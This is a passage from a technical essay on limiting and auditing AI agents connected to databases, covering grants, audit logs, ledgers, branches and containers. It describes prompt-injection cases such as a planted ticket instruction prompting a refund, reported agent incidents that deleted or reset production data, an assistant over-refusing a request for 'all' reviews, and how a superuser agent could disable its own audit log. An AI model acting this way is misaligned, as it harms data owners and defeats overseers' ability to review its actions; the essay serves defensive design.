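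The same pattern appears in smaller projects. NVD's *CVE-2025-59333 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability catalogue, describes a server called `mcp-database-server` that failed to enforce its read-only mode. Forkast, a news site, reports a way around the restrictions in another server, Postgres MCP Pro, and recommends using an account that cannot read files on the database machine. All four servers tried to enforce a rule that the PostgreSQL engine could have enforced.

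SQLite has no user accounts, so operators can't use account permissions to limit what an agent does. Trend Micro found a SQL injection flaw in Anthropic's reference server for SQLite. Anthropic had archived the server in May 2025 and did not plan to fix it, so operators have to fix the code themselves or restrict access to the database file from outside SQLite.

### What the cases leave uncounted

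Nobody has published a count of how often agents work with databases without trouble, so the cases can't show whether one deployment in a hundred or one in a million loses its data. Ma and colleagues counted published programs, not the hours that agents spend connected to live databases.

The public record also lacks cases where permissions protected a database. Replit's deletion made the news because it succeeded. When an account's limited permissions stop an agent from dropping a table, the agent gets an error message and usually tries something else. The operator may never notice, and would have little reason to write about it.

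It is tempting to argue from the cases themselves. The agents in the Replit, PocketOS, Opus 5 and Supabase cases all had more authority than their tasks needed, which seems to show that excess authority causes incidents. But excess authority is so common that this proves little. If 81.5 percent of all deployments had it, and it made no difference to the risk, four randomly chosen incidents would still all involve it with probability

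0.815<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.44

The real figure for deployments is unknown, so this is only an illustration. The better argument is based on how the database engine works, because it doesn't depend on how many similar incidents there have been. In the Opus 5 case, for example, PostgreSQL would have refused to let an account that owned nothing drop the tables.

The reports also come from people with something at stake. Crane was angry with his suppliers, Railway was defending its product, and the security companies sell protection against the problems they describe. As with SQL injection breaches, few of the reports list the exact privileges of the account involved.

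Dramatic deletions are probably overrepresented in incident databases as well. If a planted sentence led the shop's agent to make a refund within its limits, the shop might never notice, and no database would list it.

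## What the records of an agent's actions can show

If a planted sentence leads the shop's agent to make an improper refund, the shop can discover it later only if something recorded the refund and somebody checks the record. The claim that a database makes agents easier to audit covers two jobs. Before the agent sends any statements, an auditor can review its permissions to establish what it could do. Afterwards, the auditor needs an audit log, a record of who did what, to establish what it did.

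### Reading permissions from the catalogue

PostgreSQL keeps its roles, grants, policies and functions in system tables known as the catalogue, so an auditor can query them with SQL. For example, this query checks whether the agent can read card numbers:

```sql
SELECT has_column_privilege('agent_north', 'shop.orders',
                            'card_number', 'SELECT');
```

The check returns false. It covers privileges the role gets from PUBLIC or inherits from its groups, but not those of a group it would first have to switch to. A script could run it every night for every role and column and report any difference from an approved list.

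Redgate published scripts of this kind for SQL Server. One lists every table without a row-level policy, which catches new tables that a developer forgot to protect and old ones that have lost their policy. Another lists the security objects that changed in the last day.

The catalogue shows only current permissions. If a colleague gave the agent access to card numbers on Monday and revoked it on Tuesday, a review of the catalogue on Wednesday would find nothing wrong. The audit log can show such past changes. pgAudit, an open-source audit logging extension for PostgreSQL, can record every GRANT and REVOKE, and Microsoft's *SQL Server Audit Action Groups and Actions* lists a similar group of events for SQL Server.

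An auditor can also read a container's configuration, which lists the folders, network addresses and kernel features that the container may use. It is often shorter than a list of grants, but it shows less about what the agent could do with that access. At PocketOS, such a file might have shown that the agent could read the project's folders, but not that one of them held a token that could delete the production volume. A grant specifies the table and the operation. The main exception is a grant to run a definer-rights function such as `refund_north`, whose code the auditor also has to read.

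### What the three engines record

PostgreSQL's ordinary log can record each statement as the client sent it. pgAudit also records what the engine did to carry it out. In an example from the pgAudit documentation, a short program joins two pieces of text to form a table's name and then creates the table. The ordinary log contains only the program, so a search for the table's name finds nothing. pgAudit adds an entry with the finished command, including the full name. This helps when reviewing the actions of an agent, which may write the same operation differently each time.

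pgAudit logs nothing until somebody configures it. A superuser could set it up for the support agent like this:

```sql
ALTER ROLE agent_north SET pgaudit.log = 'all';
ALTER ROLE agent_north SET pgaudit.log_relation = on;
ALTER ROLE agent_north SET pgaudit.log_parameter = on;
ALTER ROLE agent_north SET pgaudit.log_rows = on;
```

The last three lines add the tables involved, the values the client passed separately from the statement, and the number of rows. The settings have to name `agent_north`, because a role doesn't inherit pgAudit settings from its groups. An administrator who configured only `support_agent` would get no entries for the agent. The time and the account name come from a prefix the administrator sets for the whole server log.

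Oracle's audit log has more columns. *UNIFIED_AUDIT_TRAIL* lists the login, the account whose privileges applied, the statement, the values passed to it separately, and an error code. Unlike pgAudit, the log also has a field for the condition that a row-level policy added to the query, so an auditor can tell, for example, that a count of tickets covered only the northern region.

According to Microsoft, the `succeeded` column in SQL Server's log shows only whether the permission check succeeded, except for logins. If a function like `refund_north` rejected a refund of 80 pounds, the log could still show the call as a success, because the agent had permission to call the function.

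| Information | PostgreSQL with pgAudit | Oracle | SQL Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and time | In the log prefix, if configured | Yes | Yes |
| Statement and object | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Values passed separately | Off by default | Yes | No column of their own |
| Refusals | In the ordinary log, as errors | Error code | Result of the permission check |
| Number of rows | Off by default | No | Only in Azure versions |
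| Contents of the rows returned | No | No | No |

An audit entry can be almost useless if it lacks the values a statement used. *How to analyze and read SQL Server Audit information*, from the database tool maker ApexSQL, shows the record of an UPDATE with placeholders such as `@Name` where the new values should have been. The same thing happens in PostgreSQL with the default pgAudit settings. Parameterized queries keep the values out of the statement, so an administrator who uses them also has to log the parameters.

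None of the three engines records the rows a query returned. If a customer complained that the agent had seen their order, an investigator would have to rerun the agent's logged query, and the table might have changed since.

The logs also can't show why the agent sent a statement. In the demonstration by Ma and colleagues, planted text led to a deletion, and the audit log recorded it as an administrative operation by an authenticated account, just as it would have recorded planned maintenance.

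### A 50-pound refund in two records

Suppose the agent refunds 50 pounds on order 142 just after reading ticket 688, whose subject line contains a planted instruction. With the settings above, pgAudit would produce entries along these lines, each with the time and the name `agent_north`:

| Number | Class | Command | Object | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56.1 | READ | SELECT | `shop.tickets` | `SELECT id, subject FROM shop.tickets WHERE id = 688;` |
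| 57.1 | READ | SELECT | | `SELECT shop.refund_north(142, 50);` |
| 57.2 | FUNCTION | EXECUTE | `shop.refund_north` | The same |
| 57.3 | WRITE | UPDATE | `shop.orders` | The UPDATE inside the function |

The investigator can read the order, the amount and the function directly. To confirm that the transaction committed, they would check that `orders` now shows a refund of 50 pounds. The reason for the refund is harder to establish. The agent read ticket 688 immediately before the refund, which suggests checking that ticket, and the planted text is still in the table unless somebody has edited it. But the sequence of entries doesn't prove that the ticket caused the refund.

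Now suppose the agent's program runs in a container, and the shop records its system calls (the requests a program makes to the kernel) and its network traffic. The program opened its database connection that morning, so at the time of the refund the record contains only one send to the database's address and one reply. The message carrying the statement is 40 bytes long, and its contents are encrypted. A refund of 45 pounds on order 371 would produce a message of the same length.

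A tool that reads SQL at the kernel, as MAP does, would help only a little. MAP logs the process, the database's address, the level of the operation and the decision, so this refund would appear only as a permitted read.

The container record does contain things that the database log lacks:

| Question | Database audit log | System calls and traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Which order, and how much? | Order 142, 50 pounds | Unreadable if encrypted |
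| Which database account? | `agent_north` | Not recorded |
| Which program sent it? | At most a client address and a name the client chose | The process and the program that started it |
| Which files did the program open? | Not recorded | File names |
| What else did it contact? | Not recorded | Addresses and amounts of data |

If another program had stolen and used the agent's password, the database log would look the same, but the container record would either lack the matching message or show that a different process sent it. The PocketOS deletion would have appeared only in the container record, as a file opened and a request sent to Railway. To use both records to investigate the refund, the investigator has to match them by time and network port.

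Neither record contains the text that the model received or wrote, so the agent's program has to save that text, along with each tool call. This transcript is the best evidence of what led to the refund. An explanation that the model gives afterwards is only more generated text and may be wrong.

The database log is much easier to use than a container's record for answering questions about data, because its entries refer to orders and tickets. The container's record is still needed if the agent can open files or reach other services.

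### Naming the caller behind the account

When several people or agents share an account, their log entries all appear under the same name. The simplest remedy in PostgreSQL is to give each agent its own login. A short-lived account for each ticket, such as `agent_ticket_688`, would also identify the ticket in every log entry, so the investigator would not have to infer it from the order of statements.

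Applications with thousands of users often use one database account for all of them and attach each user's name to the session. Oracle's log has a column for this client identifier, and SQL Server's log includes the values stored in the session. The logged name is reliable as long as only the application's own code can set it. An agent that writes its own SQL may be able to change the name, and the log would then contain whatever name the agent chose. In SQL Server, the application can prevent this by locking the session value until the connection closes.

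Oracle's newer Deep Data Security uses signed tokens. According to Oracle's *End-User Security Context*, the application sends the database two with every SQL request, one that identifies the user and one that authorizes the application. The database checks who signed the tokens, whether they were meant for this database, and whether they have expired, which typically happens after about an hour. It then replaces the application account's privileges with the user's own. According to Oracle's *Audit End-User Activity*, the log records the user's name even when many users share a connection pool.

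This design is better than a label because the name in the log is also the name that determined access. The tokens have to stay with the program that provides the SQL tool, because an agent that could read another user's token could use it.

The user's name alone can also mislead. If an employee named Ana asks an agent to tidy up old tickets and it deletes the wrong ones, a log that lists only Ana makes her appear responsible for a statement she never saw. The log needs the agent's name as well. Microsoft provides a log column for the application acting on a user's behalf, but only in Azure SQL Database. Elsewhere, a separate database account for each agent can identify it.

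For the support agent, even recording both names would not identify the customer whose words led to the refund, because that customer has no database identity. Only the ticket number connects the refund to the customer.

### Keeping a program's state in tables

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and other institutions have tried to record far more than ordinary audit logs do. *DBOS* (2020) proposed an operating system that would keep all its state, including running tasks, files and network connections, in database tables and change it only through transactions. A container would be a view of those tables, restricted to the container's own objects. *Machine Learning with DBOS* (2022) reports that the system tracks provenance for all queries and updates, meaning which operation used or changed each piece of data. Such a system could record the refund and the opening of a password file in the same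 set of tables.

Kraft, Li and colleagues (2022) built *Apiary*, a platform based on this approach that runs an application's functions inside the database. To address the main omission in ordinary logs, Apiary alters each query a function uses to read data so that it also returns the key of every row retrieved, and it stores those keys. It doesn't store the keys of rows that a query only counts or adds up, which could number in the thousands.

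At high load, Apiary's tracing reduced throughput by up to 15 percent on three standard workloads: an online shop, a hotel booking service and a social network. Manually logging the information to files on each server reduced throughput by up to 92 percent. Apiary is faster because it holds the records in memory and exports them in large batches. A crash can therefore destroy records of reads that Apiary has not yet exported, unless the operator uses a slower version that keeps them on disk.

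In one test, 150 million shop operations produced 1.2 billion trace rows, which compressed to 12.4 gigabytes, or about 83 bytes per operation. At that rate, a support agent that sent 6,000 statements a day would add about half a megabyte daily. Text logs take more space. pgAudit's documentation warns of an "enormous volume" of logging under some settings, and that the log of a bulk insert is likely to be many times the size of the data.

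*Transactions Make Debugging Easy* (Li, Kraft and colleagues, 2022) proposed using such traces to replay past events. The system, TROD, is designed to restore the data that each transaction originally saw and rerun the program's code, but this feature was still being built. Tracing added less than 100 microseconds per request, with negligible overhead on PostgreSQL, and queries over billions of recorded events took under five seconds.

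An investigator can also search TROD's tables for actions that no permission forbids. In one example, a short query finds every change to a user's profile made by someone else. The shop could similarly search for refunds to customers who had no open ticket.

These results apply only partly to agents. TROD assumes that a program keeps all shared data in the database, that it always does the same thing with the same input, and that repeating its requests to outside services does no harm. A language model can give different answers to the same input. The shop could save the model's replies and reuse them in the replay, but that would reproduce what the agent did without explaining it. Apiary also requires programmers to fix every SQL statement in advance, so it could trace calls to `refund_north` but not queries that the agent writes as it works.

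An older method fits those queries better. *Debugging Transactions and Tracking their Provenance with Reenactment* (2017) combines the engine's audit log with time travel, a feature of some engines that lets a query read a table as it was at an earlier moment. An investigator could rerun the agent's query on the old data to recover the rows that the log left out.

More detailed records also create a privacy problem. Li and colleagues note that traces may contain personal information that users have a legal right to remove. A shop that logs every value its agent handles will have a second copy of its customers' data to protect, and deleting that data is harder if nobody can alter the log.

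### Who can alter the log

An agent's account should not be able to switch off its own log. pgAudit prevents this for ordinary accounts because only a superuser can change its settings. The support agent can lift its time limit on queries, but it can't stop pgAudit from recording that change. pgAudit cannot reliably audit superusers, according to its documentation. An agent that logs in as `postgres` could therefore make a damaging change and disable the record of it.

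Google Cloud customers can also disable auditing through the web console or a command-line tool, according to *Audit for PostgreSQL using pgAudit*. An agent that found a cloud administrator's credentials might therefore be able to turn off the database's log without a database account.

Oracle has one role for managing audit policies and another for reading the results. Oracle says nobody can change or delete audit records directly with SQL commands, though an administrator can manage them through a built-in package. The database can also send key fields to the operating system's log. Oracle's *Always-on audits* points out that the database and its users can't alter that copy, so an auditor can compare it with the database's own records.

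A copy of the audit log should go to a different machine. pgAudit normally writes to files on the database server, and many of the PostgreSQL flaws fixed in 2026 let an attacker run code as the account that owns those files, which can change or delete them.

SQL Server's ledger feature makes tampering detectable. An append-only ledger table accepts new rows but rejects updates and deletions, even from administrators. The engine also computes a hash, a short value that would almost certainly change if the data did, for each block of transactions. If *r*<sub>n</sub> summarises the transactions in block *n*, and *H* is the hash function, then the block's digest is in essence

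*d*<sub>n</sub> = *H*(*r*<sub>n</sub>, *d*<sub>n−1</sub>)

Each digest depends on the one before it, so changing an old refund would change every later digest. The shop stores copies of the digests outside the database, where its administrators can't change them. Microsoft acknowledges that somebody who controls the machine can still edit the database's files. The ledger can't prevent such edits, but the shop can detect them by recomputing the digests and comparing them with the stored copies.

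A ledger protects a record after the engine has written it, whether or not the recorded action was proper, so the 50-pound refund would pass every check.

### Recorded but not reviewed

Detection depends on someone running the comparison. In *Why ledger verification is non-negotiable*, a post on Microsoft's database blog, Vanhove (2026) writes that many customers create ledger tables but never verify them. Vanhove gives no figures, but Microsoft would have little reason to make this up.

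Ordinary logs are neglected too, partly because of their size. If the support agent handles 200 tickets a day and runs 30 statements for each, it produces 6,000 statements a day. A person who spent ten seconds on each statement would need almost 17 hours to review them all, so most reviews have to begin with a filter.

A review can sensibly start with failed statements, which Oracle calls "particularly valuable to review" because they usually indicate a mistake in the permissions or an attempt to get around them. Alarms based on bursts of errors are less dependable. Redgate found that spreading an attack on row-level security over almost two days nearly eliminated its effect on the processor. The slower attack still caused just as many errors, so a daily total would have exposed it even if a check for spikes missed it.

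Neither check would catch the planted refund, because it caused no error and stayed within the function's limit. The shop could list each day's refunds from the log in seconds, but a person would have to compare each refund with its ticket, including ticket 688, to find the planted one. That might mean reviewing 20 cases instead of 6,000 statements.

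## Which agent tasks fit inside a database

A database's permissions and logs cover everything an agent does only if the agent can do its whole job in SQL. The support agent can, because the shop keeps its tickets, drafts and orders in tables. In general, a task fits if the information it needs and the results it produces are all rows in a database.

| Task | What it needs | Is SQL enough? |
|---|---|---|
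| Report last month's sales by region | Reading tables | Yes |
| Record a delivery or correct an address | Changing rows | Yes |
| Refund up to 50 pounds | A function that enforces the shop's rules | Yes |
| Prepare and file a tax return | Tables, then a government website | Only for the calculation |
| Fix a bug in the shop's website | Source files, packages and test programs | No |
| Compare competitors' prices online | A browser and the network | No |
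| Train a model to forecast demand | Large files and long-running processes | Only for very simple models |

According to *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), most agents that work with data today only read it. In the paper's tax example, SELECT is enough for an agent that estimates last quarter's revenue, but an agent that also files the tax return has to contact an outside service, and a mistake could lead to a penalty. A single request to a web service can start background jobs, write files and change tables. The agent's database account usually restricts none of this, because the service uses its own account.

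Some work on documents can also move into SQL. The same researchers had an agent read months-long conversations between two people and load the facts into tables of events, interests and relationships. A second agent then answered questions by querying the tables with SQL. It was about as accurate as a leading model that received the whole conversation, and used about a tenth as much text. But the first agent still needs access to the documents, and the second can't find anything the first left out.

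### How much agent work this covers

Published usage studies give only a rough idea of how much agent work SQL could do, because they sort the work by subject. In most of them, software development dominates. Stein (2026) classified 177,436 tools from public MCP servers in *How are AI agents used?* and found that software and IT work accounted for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of server downloads. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something rose from 27 to 65 percent of use. Much of this growth came from general tools that operate a browser or a whole computer, which SQL can't replace. The study covered only public servers, so it may undercount database work, since a company may connect its agent to its own database through a private server.

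Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering made up nearly half of about a million sampled tool calls. Customer service, sales, finance and business intelligence each made up a few percent. Coding sessions involve many calls, which inflates coding's share of the total. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) also found that software work was the largest part of what people delegated to OpenAI's Codex agent, although use by non-developers was growing faster.

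People use agents designed for office work differently. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) classified 1.2 million sessions from May 2026. Software development accounted for only 8.7 percent, while business operations, such as reconciling spreadsheets and combining updates into a report, accounted for 33.4 percent. Data analysis, sales operations and customer support together made up another 10.6 percent.

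If SQL could do all the work in those four office categories, it would cover 44 percent of sessions. The true share is probably much lower, because many of these tasks start from files or end in a document. But 82 percent of conversations that produced a database query were for someone's job, one of the highest shares for any kind of output, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026).

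### Four designs for an agent that answers questions

Even a simple reporting agent may need more than SQL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine one that answers questions such as which of two products has better sales prospects. It writes SQL to fetch the data and Python to analyse it and draw charts. They compare four designs:

| Design | Loss of usefulness | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full database access and unrestricted Python | None | Planted text or a malicious user can make the agent steal or change data, or run harmful code |
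| The model writes code to process the data but never reads the data itself | The agent can't judge whether the results answer the question | A malicious question |
| Python runs in a sandbox with only the connections it needs | None | Data can leak through the analysis and charts |
| A person or an automatic filter checks each step | Too many requests for a person, or harmless ones blocked by a filter | Mistakes by the reviewer or filter |

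The second design gives up the most because the agent can't read the results of its queries. Suppose the shop renamed a product in June and the agent searches only for the new name. An agent that could read the results might notice that sales before June were zero and try again. The agent in this design would present half a year's sales as the whole year's.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that SQL needs less sandboxing than Python. SQL is a specialised language, which limits what a statement can make the computer do, and the database can restrict each account's access. Their view is fair for ordinary queries run from an account with few permissions on an up-to-date server, but it overstates the safety of a privileged account, or of a server that lacks the fixes for the 2026 flaws that let an ordinary login run code.

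Charts are the most common reason to add Python. A query returns rows, and another program has to draw the chart. Python code has to load a library and write a file to do this, but Python can also read other files, start programs and open network connections. Database grants can't limit the code to drawing, so the operating system, a container or a virtual machine has to confine it.

PostgreSQL can calculate averages, medians, correlations and straight-line trends without Python, but a seasonal forecast would be awkward to write in SQL. SQL can also produce a crude bar chart by repeating a character, for example once for every thousand pounds of sales. For routine reports, a better option is a fixed charting program that takes the rows and a few settings, such as whether to draw bars or lines. The agent then can't design an unusual chart, but it doesn't need to run code of its own.

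### Moving more computation into the engine

An operator can also try to avoid the container by having the database engine do more. Each addition has a cost.

Recursive queries build on their own results until they find no new rows. They can list every part in a product, including the parts of its parts. With recursion, SQL can in principle carry out any computation, so no method can determine for every query whether it will finish. If someone mistakenly records a part as containing itself, a carelessly written query could run until a time limit stops it, provided the agent has not removed that limit.

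Procedural languages add loops and conditions to SQL. PostgreSQL's built-in language, PL/pgSQL, has no commands for opening files or network connections, and the database applies its usual permission checks to PL/pgSQL programs. However, allowing these programs lets the agent reach more of the engine's code and gives an auditor more to read.

Python would be much more useful, but PostgreSQL offers it only as an untrusted language, so only a superuser can create a function in it. If a superuser created a chart function from the agent's code, that code would run as the server's operating system account, with far more power than it would have in a container.

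Agents can also write parts of the database engine. In *Correctness Firewalls for Synthesized Database Components*, Amiri, Kraska and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.4 wrote code to estimate how many rows a query will match, and that it produced faster query plans than PostgreSQL's estimator. A bad estimate can slow a query but can't change its answer. That holds only if the code never crashes, loops forever or alters other data, and in a shared engine any of these could affect every user. The researchers suggest restricted languages or execution limits, so that the engine could interrupt a stuck program. They are wary of letting agents prove their own code safe, because one study they cite found that more than half of such "verified" code was wrong.

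Heavy computation also takes processor time and memory from the server's other users. An administrator can limit a container to a fixed share of both. SQL Server and Oracle can set similar limits for groups of sessions, but PostgreSQL has no built-in cap on one role's total memory or processor time. The usual remedy is to send the agent's queries to a read-only replica, so that a slow analysis does not slow the shop's website. In PostgreSQL, such a replica rejects every change to its tables and the agent's session can't switch this off, so `refund_north` would not work there. The shop also has to pay for a second server and accept slightly old data.

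### Access rules that only the application knows

Sometimes a task fits in a database, but the rules about who may see the data are somewhere else. *Access control for AI agents on Rails*, from the software consultancy Evil Martians, describes this problem in the company's own staff application. An assistant called Ocean answered employees' questions by writing SQL. The application used SQLite, which has no accounts, and its Ruby code accepted only single SELECT statements.

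When the developers asked Ocean for active peer reviews in a demonstration database, it returned the written feedback and scores. It also added a column of reviewers' names that they had not requested, even though no one was attacking the system. The application had rules about who could see which reviews, but it did not apply them to Ocean's SQL.

The developers extended those rules to specify which rows and columns Ocean may show each employee. Ocean cannot access a table that has no rule. It can still write SQL for tables that are open to all staff, but for restricted tables it must use a narrower tool with simple filters and sorting. In a repeat of the test, the hidden feedback never reached the model.

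This made Ocean slower and, at first, less helpful. One question about pending reviews and shared projects took at least six tool calls, where the original design could have used a single query. Ocean also refused to list "all" current reviews because it took the word as an attempt to get around the rules. The developers changed its instructions to explain that "all" meant everything the employee was allowed to see, and it then answered correctly under the same access rules.

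Evil Martians decided against database roles and views because they would duplicate rules that already existed in Ruby. This concern is reasonable, since two copies of a rule can become inconsistent, but the design depends on the application correctly identifying every table in a statement. The application uses a parser for PostgreSQL's version of SQL, while SQLite runs the statement. The developers therefore had to restrict Ocean to a tested subset that both support. Using SQLite's own access checks would avoid relying on a second parser.

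On PostgreSQL, the company could have kept the detailed rules in Ruby and also withheld the feedback columns from Ocean's account. Then a mistake in the Ruby code would not have exposed the feedback. An auditor could also have confirmed this by checking the grants, without reading the application's code.

### Permission to make the wrong change

An agent that keeps records needs permission to change them, and it may use that permission to make the wrong change. One safeguard is to ask a person first. *datasette-agent 0.3a0* (Willison, 2026) adds this safeguard to an agent for Datasette, an open-source tool for exploring databases. Before the agent writes anything, the user sees the SQL, the values and the required permissions, and chooses yes or no. The agent must also respect the user's own permissions. In the terminal version, however, the user can choose to approve everything automatically.

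People let agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns instead of 5, which suggests that they were watching it and stepping in when necessary. Watching works fairly well for code, which a developer can test before releasing, but badly for a live database, where a deletion can take effect before anyone has read the statement.

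A database can enforce an approval step that the agent's user can't switch off. The agent gets permission only to add rows to a table of proposed changes, and a member of staff applies them from a different account. The shop already handles draft replies in much the same way. The reviewer should see the number of affected rows as well as the SQL. In the booking example by Van hamme and colleagues, a reviewer could easily overlook the missing word "unpaid", but would probably notice that the statement would cancel 3,000 bookings instead of 40.

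Approving every step is impractical when an agent has to experiment. The agent can instead work on a branch, a writable copy of the database that is quick to create because it shares unchanged data with the original. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds loyalty levels for customers. It creates the new column on one branch and fills it in on a second, where tests show that almost every customer is in the lowest level. The agent then creates a third branch from the first, uses different thresholds, and merges this branch into the main database when the tests pass.

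Branches can also help to find the cause of an error. Suppose one of 1,000 past transactions damaged the data. The agent can replay the first 500 on a branch and check whether the damage is there, then repeat this with half of the remaining range. It needs about

log<sub>2</sub> 1000 ≈ 10

branches to find the transaction.

The older alternatives are less convenient. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), which describes a small browser-based database for agents, points out that restoring a full copy after each failure becomes resource-intensive as the data grows. Copying rows into a scratch table is error-prone and doesn't cover changes to the tables' structure. A transaction can undo its changes, but it can't keep several versions for later comparison.

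*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. In the *BranchBench* tests, no system handled all five workloads at scale. Neon read data at almost normal speed, but took 25 times as long as its competitor Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch between branches. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. These workloads can involve thousands of branches, though, and an operator who wants one branch per task for a person to review needs far fewer.

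A branch protects the live data from bad writes but doesn't keep anything secret. A branch of the shop's database would contain the card numbers, and the row-level policies would not normally apply to an agent that owned the tables there. The shop should remove sensitive columns before giving the agent a branch. It should also withhold permission to merge and the hosting credentials that create and delete branches. With that arrangement, the agent that reset a live Supabase database through Prisma would have destroyed only a copy.

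Some mistakes are found only after the merge. The operator can restore the database to an earlier moment, but this also discards other people's later changes. If the database keeps the old version of each changed row, the operator can repair the data more selectively. Neither method can recall an email or an outside payment. Anthropic classified only 0.8 percent of the tool calls in its sample as irreversible, but these included emails to customers, which a support agent may send in large numbers.

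Sandboxes can also reverse changes. The one Wang and Zheng built can capture a program's changes to files, show them to the user, and then save or discard them. A database has the advantage that it can reverse changes to several tables together while keeping the tables consistent.

### A monthly sales chart, three ways

Suppose the shop wants an agent to analyse sales each month and produce a chart. It adds an order date, `ordered_on`, to the `orders` table and creates a view and an account for this job:

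```sql
CREATE VIEW shop.monthly_sales AS
SELECT date_trunc('month', ordered_on) AS month, region,
       count(*) AS orders, sum(total - refunded) AS sales
FROM shop.orders GROUP BY 1, 2;

CREATE ROLE sales_report LOGIN CONNECTION LIMIT 2;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shopdb TO sales_report;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA shop TO sales_report;
GRANT SELECT ON shop.monthly_sales TO sales_report;
```

The view runs with the privileges of `shop_owner`, so it includes every region, which a report on the whole shop needs. The new account can read monthly totals but not individual orders.

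In the SQL-only arrangement, the agent has one tool, which sends statements as `sales_report`. The agent can compare months and regions, and a fixed program draws the chart. It can't read customers' details, alter an order, open a file or contact another computer, and it can only use the chart types the fixed program offers.

In the container-only arrangement, the agent logs in to the database as `shop_owner` and writes Python inside a container that can connect only to that database. It can now draw any chart. The container blocks access to the host's files, but the agent can read every card number and drop the `orders` table. It could also leak card numbers by copying them into a draft reply to a customer, if the person who checks the drafts missed them.

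The third arrangement uses the same container with the `sales_report` account. The container's network rule can't tell one database account from another, so the administrator should also restrict logins in `pg_hba.conf`:

```
hostssl  shopdb  sales_report  10.0.5.12/32  scram-sha-256
host     all     all           10.0.5.12/32  reject
```

PostgreSQL uses the first line that matches a connection. If the container has its own address, 10.0.5.12, code inside it can log in only as `sales_report`, even if it finds the password of a more powerful account.

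| Possible problem | SQL only | Container with the owner's account | Container with the restricted account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads card numbers | Prevented | Possible | Prevented |
| Deletes or changes orders | Prevented | Possible | Prevented |
| Reads files on the host | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Sends data straight to the internet | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Slows the shop's website with a heavy query | Possible | Possible | Possible |
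| Can't draw an unusual chart | Yes | No | No |

"Prevented" assumes that the engine and the container work as designed. The combined arrangement exposes both to attack, because the agent can send SQL to the engine and run general code on the host's kernel, while SQL alone exposes only the engine. But the two barriers protect different things. Code that escaped from the container could read the host's files, but it would still have only the `sales_report` account unless it found the password to an account with more privileges and an address from which that account may connect. An agent that broke through the engine could read card numbers but still couldn't reach the host's files from its container.

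If the report may later need individual orders, the shop can separate fetching the data from drawing the chart. Wang and Zheng's sandbox can run a task as a series of stages with different access. One stage would query the database, and the next would run the agent's Python on the rows without a network connection. For monthly totals, it is simpler to export the view to a file and put it in a container with no network. The file would have only 24 rows for a year of sales in two regions. The agent couldn't fetch more data to answer a follow-up question, but that hardly matters for a fixed monthly report.

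None of these arrangements stops the agent from choosing the wrong data. Ang, Huang and colleagues describe a database in which a table named `ActivityHistory` looks like the obvious place to count sales activities but records changes, while the activities are in two other tables. The view reduces this risk for the shop because a person has already defined sales as order totals minus refunds. An agent with the owner's account could ignore the view and add up `total` alone, and the chart would look just as convincing.
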